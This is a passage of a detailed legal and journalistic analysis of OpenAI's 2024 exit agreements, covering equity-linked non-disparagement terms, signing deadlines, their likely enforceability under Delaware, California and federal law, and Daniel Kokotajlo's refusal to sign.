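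Either side could still ask a court for an injunction, so OpenAI could have sought, before the arbitrator ruled, an order to take down a former employee's post. Under paragraph 18, if a court struck out one clause, the rest of the agreement would remain, so an employee freed from the ban on disparagement would still be bound by the waiver of claims.

### Three invented cases

Six months after signing the release, the engineer might publish a post arguing that OpenAI rushed the safety tests on a new model. If the engineer knows this from working there, the post probably breaches paragraph 12, however polite it is. If the post relies only on published reports, it could still breach paragraph 14. A measured post that explains the evidence would breach it only if "reasonably calculated" refers to likely effect, but a post urging everyone to stop trusting OpenAI would probably breach it on either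 reading. The engineer would have to guess which reading an arbitrator would choose, with $1.25 million at stake.

Paragraph 5 allows a departing employee to file a formal complaint with a federal agency, even one that embarrasses OpenAI, because it says "nothing herein" could stop an employee from filing charges. Protection for an informal tip is a little less certain, because paragraph 5 refers to charges, hearings and investigations, and the broader permission to communicate with agencies appears only as an exception to the arbitration rules. OpenAI would have been unlikely to win an argument on that distinction. But the permission covers only state and federal agencies, so a letter to a senator or a foreign regulator would not clearly qualify.

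In the last case, a friend asks over dinner why the engineer never talks about OpenAI. The engineer can safely decline to answer and can probably admit to signing a release. But the honest explanation, "I promised not to criticise them, and they can take my equity if I do", discloses two of the terms and breaks paragraph 10. The engineer could tell a spouse this, but not a sister. If the friend is considering a job at OpenAI, giving a frank opinion of the company might also count as interference.

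### Press summaries of the penalties

Piper correctly reported that departing staff could lose vested equity either by declining to sign the release or by violating it. The company agreement and the termination letter set the penalty for declining, and paragraph 11 of the release set the penalty for a violation.

The assurance in OpenAI's first response covered people who declined to sign, but not those who signed and later broke the agreement. In the message that Bloomberg quoted on 23 May, OpenAI went further and wrote that it would not cancel "any vested units", whether or not the person had signed.

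Business Insider reported that OpenAI could take back equity from departing employees who did not sign "a non-disparagement agreement". That was accurate in practice, although OpenAI asked only for a release of claims in the termination letter.

The release covered statements calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, which would hardly include grumbling to a spouse, and paragraph 5 protected complaints to agencies. Gizmodo's report that "speaking negatively about OpenAI" would put a former employee's equity at risk was therefore too broad. Even so, a former employee with most of their savings in units, and no lawyer to explain the exceptions, would have been wise to act as if it were true.

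### Differences between versions

Vox added three versions of the exit documents to its second report on 23 May 2024, one of which is the letter and release described above. The clearest sign of a change is a passage Vox quotes from later documents, which OpenAI sent to a man who had refused to sign the first set and sought legal advice.

In the first letter, OpenAI told leavers to sign to "retain" their units. In the later documents, it warned that without a signature "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events". OpenAI cited section 4 of the Unit Grant Agreements as its authority in the first letter, but "company policy" in the later passage. The later passage also referred to the General Release by name, so the recipient could no longer assume that another waiver would do. OpenAI described the loss of tender offers there as one consequence "among other things", without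 listing the others.

OpenAI's exit agreements had not always involved equity. The agreement of the 2017 employee who asked HR for permission to speak included a non-disparagement promise, but they had worked at OpenAI when it was purely a nonprofit and had no equity to threaten them with.

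## What OpenAI told staff who hesitated to sign

The company agreement gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release and keep their vested units, but OpenAI pressed some of them to sign within a week. Vox reviewed emails in which employees asked for more time to get legal advice. OpenAI's representatives responded by repeating the deadline or bringing up the employees' equity.

### Seven days to decide

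In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, the limit set in paragraph 24 of the release. In the spring of 2024, one employee asked for another week to review them. A representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". This was in effect a refusal, although Vox called it "pushback" and did not report whether OpenAI later relented.

Another employee asked for two more weeks. The representative told this person that not signing "could impact your equity", and added, "That's true for everyone, and we're just doing things by the book."

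An extra week would have given the first employee 14 days in total, and two extra weeks would have given the second employee 21, both well within the 60 days. The release lapsed after seven days, but OpenAI had written it and could have issued a new copy with a later date. Neither representative mentioned the 60 days in the sentences Vox quoted.

The representative's remark about equity came in reply to a request for two more weeks, so it sounded like a warning that the employee could lose their units just by delaying. The representative may have meant only that the company agreement provided for cancellation if someone never signed, which was true.

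Vox asked four experts in employment and labour law whether OpenAI's conduct was standard. The only one it quoted, Chambord Benton-Hayes, criticised the threat to vested equity and did not address the deadline. Weaker evidence about the deadline comes from a lawyer who drafts such agreements and contacted a commentator to defend OpenAI. The lawyer thought much of what the company had done was normal, but called a seven-day limit highly unusual and said 21 days would not be. The employee who asked for two more weeks was asking for 21 days in total.

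A lawyer would have needed some of that time just to read the contracts. In its termination letter, OpenAI referred to two company agreements and to the employee's own unit grant agreements, all of which affected what the employee could lose.

The release also contained statements about legal advice that were hard to reconcile with these emails. In paragraph 7, the employee acknowledged having "been advised to consult with legal counsel". In paragraph 9, they confirmed that they were signing without "duress or undue influence", and that they had either used a lawyer of their own choice or "elected not to retain legal counsel". An employee who had asked for a week to get legal advice but couldn't get it in time would have had to sign a statement that they had chosen not to hire a lawyer.

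Even a vague warning put a lot of pressure on staff when so much money was involved. If the engineer with $1.25 million in vested units saw a 5% risk of losing them by holding out, the expected loss was $62,500. Most former employees gave in, according to Vox.

### The man who sought legal advice

One employee declined to sign, sought legal advice and challenged the legality of OpenAI's demand. The company then sent him the later exit documents, in which it threatened to exclude him from future tender offers "or other liquidity opportunities" instead of cancelling his units. He called what he faced when he left a "legal retaliation toolbox".

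Piper thought OpenAI had switched to a new approach because it did not want to defend the old one. This is plausible, because cancelling someone's vested units for refusing to promise silence relied on a generous reading of the release clause, whereas section 7.9 of the company agreement plainly let the manager choose who took part in a tender offer.

But OpenAI may already have been changing its paperwork for everyone. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff in a leaked message that the team had noticed the cancellation provision about a month earlier. The new warning also began "If you have any vested Units", which sounds more like a standard form than a reply to one man's legal challenge. If it was, his challenge may have had little to do with the change, and OpenAI was preparing to threaten other departing employees with exclusion too.

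The new wording did not withdraw the earlier threat to cancel vested equity. The company agreement still contained the 60-day cancellation rule, so he could not safely assume that exclusion from sales was the worst that could happen.

### Why exclusion comes close to cancellation

Vox reported that equity often made up most of an OpenAI employee's expected pay, so being unable to turn units into cash mattered a great deal. According to Business Insider, startup employees accept relatively low starting salaries in the hope of a large gain later.

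Holders could not get around an exclusion by selling privately, because the Aestas, LLC agreement required the company's consent even for indirect transfers and for transfers of "any portion of the economics" of a holding. The engineer therefore couldn't remain the named owner of the units and sell a friend the right to the profits without that consent.

OpenAI still restricts sales in this way. It warns on its website that nobody may transfer its equity without written consent. It counts a pledge as a transfer, so a holder needs permission to use the equity as security for a loan. It also lists "forward" contracts, in which a holder typically takes money now and promises to hand over the equity later. According to the notice, unauthorised deals "may result in the invalidation of the underlying equity", so a holder who tried to get around an exclusion in one of these ways could lose the equity.

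SoftBank's December 2024 tender offer gives some idea of what exclusion could cost. If the eligible people had sold as much as SoftBank was willing to buy, they would have received an average of about $4 million each. Fortune reported that sellers had to have received their equity more than two years earlier, a condition the engineer's first grant would have met. If excluded, the engineer would have kept every unit but missed the chance to sell some for about $2.3 million in cash.

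Exclusion was still better than cancellation for someone who could wait for the money, because OpenAI could reverse the exclusion later and the units might rise in value in the meantime. They did rise, and at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the engineer's holding would have been worth around $12 million on paper, before allowing for any new equity issued since. But nobody could count on that in the spring of 2024, and the engineer would still have needed OpenAI's permission to sell.

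For OpenAI, excluding someone from tender offers had advantages over cancelling their units. Cancellation would have been a definite act that the person could contest before an arbitrator, whereas exclusion only required the manager to leave them out of a sale. Cancellation would also have given the person less reason to stay quiet, since they would have had no units left to lose. Someone excluded from one tender offer could still hope to join the next, and might avoid criticising OpenAI for years for that reason.

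### How far the emails can be trusted

Vox described two cases with a seven-day limit, two employees who asked for more time, and one man who sought legal advice. Some of these may be the same person, so the whole account might be based on correspondence with only two or three departing employees.

A few people's files could easily fill the "hundreds of pages" of documents that Vox had, since the Aestas, LLC agreement alone runs to more than 50 pages. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* changed the description to "hundreds of leaked documents", which can make the leak seem larger.

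These leavers also chose to share their papers with a journalist, and people who felt badly treated were probably more likely to do that. Someone who signed on the first day would have had no dispute with OpenAI to show anyone. But those who signed had promised to keep the terms secret and could lose their units by revealing them, so there may be worse cases that nobody reported. Vox reported that most people gave in, but did not say how many.

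The recipient's name and exact departure date are redacted from the published termination letter, so an outsider can't match the letter to a particular email or work out how much of the 60 days remained when OpenAI replied.

The deadline may also have been less firm than it sounded. One commentator who followed the reporting wrote that OpenAI always extended it when someone challenged it. But the commentator relied on Vox's documents and gave only one example, which doesn't show that OpenAI always did so. If it did, the deadline mostly harmed people who believed it was firm and signed before they had found a lawyer.

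The best evidence that the pressure was widespread is an OpenAI representative's statement, "That's true for everyone," which described a general rule linking equity to signing. The seven-day limit was probably routine too, since it was part of what looks like a standard release. There is less reason to think that representatives regularly refused extra time, since that depended on how they handled each request.

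OpenAI had also tied equity to signing before these emails. Fortune (2024) quoted a post by Jacob Hilton, who had left OpenAI a little over a year earlier and signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". Hilton doesn't mention a seven-day deadline, so his post supports the claim that the threat to equity worked, but not that OpenAI rushed people.

There is much less evidence for the threat to exclude people from sales. Vox reported only one person who received it, and no case in which OpenAI kept someone out of a sale for refusing to sign.

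The emails also don't show who was responsible. Vox did not name the representatives and wrote that it was "not clear who authorized" the warning about tender offers. The phrase "by the book" suggests that at least one representative was following instructions, but it could also have been a polite way to end the discussion.

### OpenAI's reply about tender offers

Vox asked OpenAI whether it had excluded former employees from equity sales to use against them, or planned to. A spokesperson said that former employees had "historically" been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and said, "we don't expect that to change."

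This would have reassured someone worried about joining a rival. But the man who received the warning faced exclusion because he had not signed, regardless of his next employer, and an equal price would not help him if OpenAI did not let him sell. The spokesperson's "we don't expect" was a forecast rather than a commitment, and the spokesperson did not withdraw the warning or say whether anyone else had received it.

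Even the part about employers is doubtful. A CNBC report from June, republished by Newsio (2024), described an internal OpenAI document saying that, under new rules for selling equity, former employees working for competitors would "no longer be excluded from official tender offers". This implies that the earlier rules had excluded them, or at least allowed OpenAI to exclude them. The spokesperson's reply could still have been accurate if OpenAI had never applied the exclusion or had given these former employees another way to sell at the same price. Either way, the reply was misleading to anyone who wanted to know whether OpenAI could keep them out of a tender offer.

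In the same article, Piper called on OpenAI to promise not to bar anyone from selling because they had refused to sign a document or criticised the company. In its fuller statement to Vox that day, OpenAI repeated that it would never take away vested equity, but did not mention tender offers.

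## Would the terms have held up in court?

No court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's exit terms, so even interpretations that look strong are untested. OpenAI maintains that it never cancelled anyone's vested units. If so, former employees had no cancellation to challenge. The release also required private arbitration for most disputes, so the outcome of any such case might never become public.

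An engineer who refused to sign could have sued on the grounds that OpenAI had no right to cancel $1.25 million of vested units. One who signed and then criticised the company could have argued in court that the promise of silence was invalid, but that case would have been harder because OpenAI could cite the signed agreement.

Few lawyers have commented publicly, and most of those who did said only a sentence or two. Chambord Benton-Hayes's phrase "egregious and unusual", which Business Insider also quoted, describes custom and doesn't settle whether the threat to vested equity was lawful. The contracts lawyer who defended OpenAI to a commentator thought that people who receive equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, and that anyone who signs without legal advice has only themselves to blame. But the same lawyer objected to the deadline and thought it unfair to treat a "release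 of claims" as a promise never to criticise the company or mention the agreement. Another lawyer argued on an internet forum that the silence terms were probably unenforceable under general contract principles, but was not licensed in California or Delaware and had seen only press reports.

### Could a "general release" include a promise of silence?

Section 7.5(c) of the company agreement made vested units conditional on "a general release of claims", and a promise about future speech does not waive a claim. Delaware courts interpret a contract's words as a reasonable outsider would have understood them. Piper wrote that nobody she had spoken to at OpenAI gave the line much thought, and that even a careful reader might have expected only a waiver of claims.

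Staff could also have pointed to how the company made the Aestas, LLC agreement. The manager signed it for itself and for the members, as their attorney-in-fact. Delaware courts often read an unclear agreement against the manager who drafted it if the investors had no part in negotiating it.

OpenAI's best reply comes from the requirement that the release be acceptable in "form and substance". A right to approve the wording alone would not have needed the word "substance". The clause also lists three kinds of right that a release must not reduce, and freedom to criticise the company isn't among them. OpenAI could argue that the drafters considered limits and chose to leave that one out.

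But all three limits protect things that a waiver of claims could take away: indemnification, missed payouts, and rights over later events. The drafters were probably thinking only about waivers. If "acceptable" meant any terms at all, as OpenAI's reading seems to allow, the company could also have told the engineer to work unpaid for a year or hand back half the units. Delaware law implies a duty of good faith in every contract, and its LLC statute doesn't let an agreement remove it. An arbitrator would probably have looked for a narrower meaning of "acceptable".

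The limit about later events also conflicts with the General Release, and this conflict does not concern what the employee may say. Suppose the engineer leaves on 1 June, a manager falsely tells a prospective employer on 4 June that the engineer stole code, and the engineer signs on 6 June. Paragraph 6 of the release waives the defamation claim because it covers conduct up to the date of signing. Section 7.5(c) did not let the company require that waiver, because the lie came after the departure. OpenAI could argue that the limit bound only Aestas and left the employer free to ask for more, but that argument is weak because Aestas was the entity that would have cancelled the units.

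In its termination letter, OpenAI promised to provide the release agreement, so even an engineer who sent nothing could have argued that the company had never supplied one that met its own rules.

The narrower reading therefore looks stronger, unless the unpublished Unit Grant Agreements defined "general release" to include a promise to stay silent. People who sign a contract are generally bound by its definitions, even unusual ones they did not read.

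### Did OpenAI give anything in return?

A contract generally requires each side to give something of value, called consideration, and a company gives none by promising only what it already owes. A departing engineer with vested units had already done the work to earn them. On this view, OpenAI gave nothing in return for the engineer's lifelong promise, because it offered only to let the engineer keep property they already owned.

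OpenAI would have replied that the engineer never owned the units unconditionally. It granted them on the understanding that a leaver would sign a release, so keeping them after departure was a real benefit that depended on signing. This is a good answer for the waiver of claims.

The argument that OpenAI gave consideration by letting an engineer keep vested units is weaker for the promise of silence than for the waiver, because it depends mostly on what "general release" meant in the contracts. If it meant only a waiver, an engineer who signed a plain waiver was entitled to keep every unit, and OpenAI gave nothing for the additional promise. If it meant whatever document OpenAI chose, the units were still at risk, and letting the engineer keep them was consideration for that promise too.

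OpenAI had two fallback arguments. It could say that its promises to arbitrate disputes and give up its own right to a jury were consideration, since courts don't usually ask whether an exchange was fair and even a small promise can support a large one. It could also say that it had settled a genuine disagreement by giving up its claim to cancel the units. Contract law often accepts the surrender of a doubtful claim as consideration if the party giving it up honestly believed in it. But paragraph 1 of the release lists the vested units as the only thing the employee received, which makes both arguments look like afterthoughts.

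The company could have avoided much of this trouble at little expense. The lawyer on the forum suggested that it could have offered something extra, such as its own promise not to disparage the employee. A few weeks of severance would also have been enough. The company's case was weakest against anyone who signed without having vested units to keep.

### Could a seven-day offer stand beside a 60-day right?

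OpenAI could argue that the 60-day deadline set when the units would be cancelled, while the seven-day deadline set how long a particular offer stayed open. Section 7.5(c) did not require the company to keep the same document available for the full 60 days.

That works if OpenAI was willing to issue a fresh copy. Suppose instead that the engineer returned a signed release on day 20, and OpenAI rejected it as late, offered no replacement, and canceled the units on day 60 for lack of a valid release. The engineer could then rely on an old rule of contract law that a party who prevents a condition from being met can't benefit from that failure. OpenAI controlled which releases were acceptable, so it would have had great difficulty justifying why the engineer should bear the loss.

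An engineer who signed under the shorter deadline would have needed a different argument, such as economic duress. In California, economic duress means roughly that one side's wrongful threat left a reasonable person with no practical choice but to agree. The engineer would point to the threat to the units and the refusal of extra time. OpenAI would point to paragraph 9, in which the engineer denied any duress, and argue that the engineer could have refused to sign and contested a cancellation later. Arbitrators hear many people say they felt pressured into a contract, and this would probably have been one of the harder arguments to win.

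### Delaware law or California law?

OpenAI's documents fell under at least two legal systems. California law governed the release, under paragraph 23. Delaware law most likely governed the Aestas company agreement, because Aestas was a Delaware company, but the agreement's governing-law clause is not public. The power to cancel equity came from that agreement, so a dispute with an engineer who refused to sign the release would have started under Delaware law, while a dispute with one who signed and then spoke out would have started under California law.

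Delaware was the better place for OpenAI to defend the terms. Its courts had just become much readier to enforce agreements under which people lose money after leaving a firm. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie*, decided in January 2024, a financial firm's partnership agreement let it withhold payments from former partners who competed with it. A lower court had found the terms unreasonable. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, Delaware's highest court reversed that decision and stressed that people are free to make "good and bad contracts" and that the law enforces both. Exceptions remained for unconscionable terms, bad faith and other extraordinary circumstances.

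That case concerned a partnership, and Delaware's partnership statute has an express policy of respecting partners' agreements. In December, the court extended the rule to ordinary companies in *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge* (2024). Rutledge had managed a plant for a car-parts company and received restricted stock units, which he agreed to forfeit if he joined a competitor within nine months of leaving. The law firm Littler (2024) noted that the court did not apply a stricter test to repayment of benefits that had already vested. Ogletree Deakins reported that a federal appeals court then sent the case back for a decision on whether Rutledge had broken the agreement, without any inquiry into whether its terms were reasonable.

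These decisions helped OpenAI by undermining the argument that vested equity is automatically safe from forfeiture and by making it harder to challenge a clear condition just because it was harsh. Delaware's limited liability company statute also favours freedom of contract, and it expressly lets an agreement penalise members who break its terms.

Rutledge's agreements, however, stated in advance what would cost him the stock. OpenAI's staff had agreed to sign a "general release", and learned what the company meant by it when they left. A court that enforces contracts as written would still have to decide what this unclear condition meant, and *LKQ* gives no reason to favour OpenAI's interpretation.

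Mayer Brown (2025) explains that courts skip the test of reasonableness under this rule when the employee leaves voluntarily, because a person who resigns can choose between the money and a competing job. That reasoning would not have covered an engineer whom OpenAI had laid off. It is unclear whether Delaware would apply it to someone who had resigned, joined no competitor, and only declined to sign a document, but the court's language about freedom of contract is broad enough to allow it.

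California employees might have been able to avoid Delaware law. Section 925 of California's Labor Code bars employers from requiring people who mainly live and work in the state to give up the protection of California law as a condition of employment. An employee can void such a term unless their own lawyer helped negotiate it. OpenAI might have replied that the units were an investment in a separate company, unrelated to the conditions of employment, but it offered them to recruits as pay, and the termination letter covered both the job and the units. The engineer would have had a respectable argument for applying California law to everything.

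### California's protection of wages

Section 206.5 of the Labor Code forbids employers from requiring a release of claims to wages due unless they have already paid those wages. A release that breaks this rule is void, and an employer who demands one commits a misdemeanour. If vested units counted as wages, OpenAI could not withhold them to get a signature.

The California Supreme Court's decision in *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009) supports both sides. Citigroup let employees take part of their pay as discounted stock, which they would lose if they resigned within two years. Schachter, a stockbroker, resigned early and lost both the stock and the pay that had gone into it. The court treated incentive pay, including profit-sharing, as wages. But it ruled for Citigroup because an employee earns such pay only by meeting the conditions attached to it, and Schachter had not stayed long enough.

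OpenAI could argue that signing the release was one more condition for earning the units, so the engineer had not fully earned them by the last day of work and was owed no wages. It could add that the units had no fixed cash value and paid nothing until there were profits to share. In an earlier case involving IBM, a federal appeals court had decided that stock options were not wages under California law.

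The engineer could answer that *Schachter* concerned a condition about work. Schachter left before the two years were up, whereas the engineer had worked the full period required for 2,500 units to vest. A demand that arises only after the work is finished and requires the worker to give up legal claims looks a lot like what section 206.5 prohibits. This is a plausible extension of *Schachter*, but that case did not involve a release, so the argument is not settled law.

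### California's limits on secrecy and penalties

Government Code section 12964.5 gave former employees a stronger argument. Since 2022, it has barred exit agreements from prohibiting the disclosure of unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination and any other conduct the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. If a non-disparagement clause restricts disclosures about workplace conditions, the agreement must also state, in substantially the statute's wording, that the employee may still discuss unlawful acts. A term that breaks these rules is unenforceable.

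The published General Release lacks the required sentence. Its secrecy clause allows disclosures about sexual harassment and abuse, but that is much narrower than the required wording, and its non-disparagement clause has only a general exception for rights that employees cannot waive. OpenAI could argue that this exception was close enough. That argument looks weak, because the required sentence is meant to tell people in plain words what they may discuss, and an engineer reading "to the extent that such rights cannot be waived" would need a lawyer to know that.

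The statute expressly permits a general waiver of claims in an exit agreement, and it lets employers protect trade secrets and other confidential information that doesn't involve unlawful acts. If the engineer wrote that managers had punished a colleague for reporting discrimination, the statute would probably protect the post. A post arguing that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests would be protected only if the engineer reasonably thought the rushing was illegal, or perhaps if the missing sentence made the whole clause unenforceable. OpenAI would have relied on paragraph 18 to ask the arbitrator to strike out as little as possible.

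The same section requires an employer to tell departing employees that they may consult a lawyer, and to give them at least five business days to do so. Seven calendar days normally include five business days, so OpenAI's seven-day deadline usually met the minimum, though a public holiday could have left fewer than five.

Paragraph 11, which let OpenAI recover the vested units after a breach, also had a problem under California law. A contract can set the damages for a breach in advance, but the amount must bear a reasonable relationship to the harm the parties could have expected. Under paragraph 11, the engineer would have lost $1.25 million for a critical post, while a colleague with $50,000 in vested units would have lost $50,000 for publishing the same words. Because the loss depended on the size of the person's grant, it is hard to describe as an estimate of the damage to OpenAI. The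 company could reply that it was only taking back what it had paid for the promise, but an arbitrator would have to accept that the units were payment for silence.

### Age claims and the 21-day rule

Federal law sets a clearer limit for workers aged 40 or over. They can waive federal age-discrimination claims in an exit agreement only if the employer gives them at least 21 days to consider it, or 45 days if the offer is part of a group exit programme. The employer must also give them seven days after signing to change their minds, and something of value beyond what they were already entitled to.

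The published release waived claims under the federal age-discrimination statute, but gave the employee only seven days to sign and no right to revoke. If OpenAI used this version for a 45-year-old, the waiver of age claims was almost certainly invalid. In *Oubre v. Entergy Operations* (1998), the US Supreme Court let a worker who had signed a defective release bring an age claim, even though she had kept the money she received for signing.

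OpenAI may have had a different version for older staff. The published copy has blank paragraphs and a stray mention of revocation, which would make sense if someone had removed the age-waiver terms from a longer form. This is a guess, since the copy does not show the recipient's age.

In any case, the rule would have done little to free the engineer to speak. It invalidates the waiver of age claims but doesn't affect the rest of the agreement, including the promise to stay silent.

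### The labour board and *McLaren Macomb*

A National Labor Relations Board ruling provided broader grounds for challenging OpenAI's terms. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), a hospital had permanently laid off employees and offered them severance agreements with confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The board ruled that offering such terms was unlawful if they were broad enough to make employees give up their labour rights, even if no employee signed and the employer never enforced them.

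The law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) explains that these rights belong to non-supervisory employees, including those in non-union workplaces. Many of OpenAI's engineers and researchers would have qualified, but people who managed a team might not have. The rights cover pay, conditions and workplace safety, so a former employee's objections to how OpenAI releases its models could easily fall outside them.

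OpenAI's release had an exception for protected labour rights, so the company could argue that its terms were narrower than the hospital's. The counterargument is that a general exception does not tell an ordinary employee what is still allowed. Leavers also had to keep the release's terms secret, which would make it hard for them to compare terms and act together. Under the law in spring 2024, a complaint to the board would have been serious.

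Relying on the decision would be riskier today. In *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb*, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the case without endorsing or rejecting the board's stricter standard. The law firm Fredrikson reports that the standard remained the board's binding precedent afterwards. In February 2025, the board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance telling regional offices to apply the decision to agreements people had already signed. Perkins Coie (2026) points out that this left the decision itself in place.

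The board applied *McLaren Macomb* again in April 2026. Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* (2026) explains that the board declined to reconsider the standard because it lacked the three-member majority it traditionally needs to overturn a precedent. Republicans have since gained a 3–1 majority, according to Jackson Lewis (2026). Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* (2026) reports that in August the board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, announced that she had asked the board to overrule *McLaren Macomb* in a pending case, *Valley Radiology*.

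Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reported that the new majority's first reversal, in September, concerned discipline for workers' outbursts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026) stresses that the decisions on Carey's list stay binding until the board overrules them in an actual case, and the board does not appear to have overruled *McLaren Macomb* by November. The filing deadline is a more basic obstacle for former OpenAI employees. Workers generally have six months to file a charge with the board, so a complaint about an offer from spring 2024 would be far too late unless the board treated keeping the agreement in force as a continuing violation.

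### Why a doubtful clause can still deter

A contract term can change how people behave even if a court would probably refuse to enforce it. Suppose a lawyer tells the engineer, who has signed, that there is an 80% chance of winning a dispute over a post criticizing OpenAI. An engineer who lost would forfeit the units and might also have to pay $300,000 in legal fees for both sides, for a total of $1.55 million. A 20% chance of losing that much has an expected cost of $310,000, before the engineer's share of the arbitration costs. Few people would pay that to publish a blog post that earns them nothing.

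OpenAI had less to lose in a dispute than a former employee did. It could afford the legal fees, and losing to one former employee in a private arbitration would not have stopped it from sending the same document to the next one. It also didn't need to start a case, because most former employees had good reason to keep quiet as long as they thought it might.

Secrecy prolonged the uncertainty. Departing employees could show the release to a lawyer but not to former colleagues, so they could not easily share the cost of advice or learn that someone else had objected successfully. A public ruling would have clarified everyone's position, but OpenAI's use of arbitration and confidentiality made one unlikely.

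Employers also risk fairly little by asking for too much. If an arbitrator had struck out the non-disparagement clause, the rest of the release would have stayed in force under paragraph 18, and OpenAI would still have had roughly the waiver it could have asked for at the start.

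## Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal and the accounts of those who signed

People who signed OpenAI's release promised to keep its terms secret, so for years hardly anyone discussed them in public. Daniel Kokotajlo could discuss them because he refused to sign. He left in April 2024 expecting to lose most of his family's wealth. After OpenAI released most former employees from their promises that May, several people who had signed also explained how the terms had affected them, though they disagreed about how much the terms had mattered.

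### Why Kokotajlo left

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and the company asked him to forecast progress in AI. According to a New York Times report that NZ Herald republished in June 2024, he had once predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do anything a person can, might arrive in 2050. By 2024 he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2027, and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity.

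He also came to think OpenAI's safety procedures rarely slowed anything down. He cited a 2022 test in India of Microsoft's Bing search engine, which some OpenAI employees believed was running an unreleased version of the GPT-4 model. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not waited for approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. A Microsoft spokesperson disputed this at the time and said the test had not used GPT-4.

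In 2023 Kokotajlo told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". He said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. That November the board fired Altman, who returned within days, and three board members who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. "That sort of sealed the deal," Kokotajlo told Goldman in *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). He had already been thinking about leaving and later regretted not leaving sooner. When he resigned, he wrote to his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

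### The decision not to sign

Kokotajlo gave his fullest account in a thread on 4 June 2024, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *OpenAI #8* (2024). OpenAI had asked him to sign paperwork with a non-disparagement clause, which he understood as a ban on "anything critical of the company". He concluded from the documents and his exchanges with OpenAI that he would lose his vested units in 60 days if he refused to sign.

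Kokotajlo and his wife "thought hard about it" and decided that his freedom to speak up later mattered more to them than the equity. He told OpenAI that he could not sign because he did not think the policy was ethical. The company accepted this, he wrote, "and we parted ways".

This sounds calmer than the emails other departing employees received about deadlines and equity. But OpenAI could accept his refusal and still apply the penalty, and Kokotajlo seems to have expected that. In an online discussion that spring, he wrote about "the equity I gave up" as if it were already gone.

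A forum user called simeon_c proposed raising money to reward Kokotajlo for refusing to sign. Kokotajlo replied that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future, was not yet sure what he would want to say, and was "a bit scared of media attention". He did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

His uncertainty helps explain why so many other people signed. Someone with no plans to criticise OpenAI could sign without giving up anything they wanted at the time, and keep units that might be worth millions. Kokotajlo was in much the same position, but he was willing to give up his units to remain free to criticise the company, even though he might never do so.

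### What the units were worth

Kokotajlo told simeon_c that the units were hard to value but probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. When another commenter asked what the percentage meant, he confirmed that the family had about $15 left for every $85 he gave up, which means that the net worth figure included the units.

The New York Times, citing Kokotajlo, put the value of the units at roughly $1.7 million. If both numbers are right, the family had about $2 million in total, of which about $300,000 was not in the units.

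In September 2024 TIME reported that refusing to sign would have cost Kokotajlo about $2 million in equity, but the $1.7 million figure is the better one to use because it came from him. TIME may have rounded up, or it may have confused the value of his units with his family's total wealth, which was also about $2 million. A rise in OpenAI's valuation could also explain the difference. If the $1.7 million was based on the $86 billion valuation from early 2024, the same units would have been worth $2 million at a valuation of about $101 billion.

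### What he still could not say

Kokotajlo refused to sign but was still bound by the confidentiality duty he had accepted when he joined. He told simeon_c that he was "still not completely free to speak" but had taken on no additional obligations when he left. That September, TIME still described him as bound by confidentiality agreements.

Kokotajlo's hiring agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell exactly what it covered. He could still give his opinion of OpenAI, criticise it using public information, and tell people what it had asked him to sign. Someone who had signed the release risked losing their units if they told people what OpenAI had asked them to sign, and possibly if they did either of the other two things.

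The hiring agreements may also have put vested equity at risk. Jacob Hilton wrote in June 2024 that, under the company's sign-on agreements, employees could lose their vested equity if OpenAI fired them for "cause". *OpenAI #8* quotes Hilton as saying that "cause" included a breach of confidentiality and that OpenAI had recently withdrawn the clause. His account partly explains the term, which the published pages of the company agreement use without defining. The clause should not have affected Kokotajlo, who resigned, though OpenAI could still have sued him for damages if he disclosed secrets.

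Kokotajlo did discuss some internal matters. His account of the Bing test relied on what he had been told while at the company. In August 2024 he told Goldman that the number of staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what researchers could publish. OpenAI does not appear to have taken legal action over these disclosures. It may have decided that none of the information was secret enough to matter, or that suing a well-known critic would do more harm than his remarks.

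### Did he lose the units?

Kokotajlo most likely kept his vested equity, although the evidence comes from other people. According to *OpenAI #8*, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented him without charge, referred to the restoration of his equity in a June 2024 opinion piece for CNN. In April 2025 the writer Scott Alexander, who had worked with Kokotajlo on a forecast of AI progress, told Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that Kokotajlo had "attempted to sacrifice millions of dollars". Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also did not say he had lost the money when she introduced him, describing the refusal as "risking giving up" the money.

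The dates also help explain OpenAI's claim that it had never cancelled anyone's vested units. Kokotajlo left in April, so his 60 days could not have run out before the end of May, and by then OpenAI had promised not to cancel any. Nobody knows what it would have done if Vox had published a month later.

Lessig's word "restoration" therefore probably means that OpenAI confirmed Kokotajlo could keep units he thought he had lost. Altman's apology on 18 May had not fully settled this. He invited former employees who had signed the old agreements to contact him, but a commenter replying to simeon_c noticed that this left out Kokotajlo, who had signed nothing.

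It is less clear whether Kokotajlo has ever been able to turn the units into cash. Keeping them did not guarantee that he could sell them in a tender offer.

### Was he the first to refuse?

A person close to the company told Piper that they did not know of anyone before Kokotajlo who had refused to sign. In its May 2024 statement, however, OpenAI said it had not taken vested equity "even when people didn't sign the departure documents", which implies that others had also refused.

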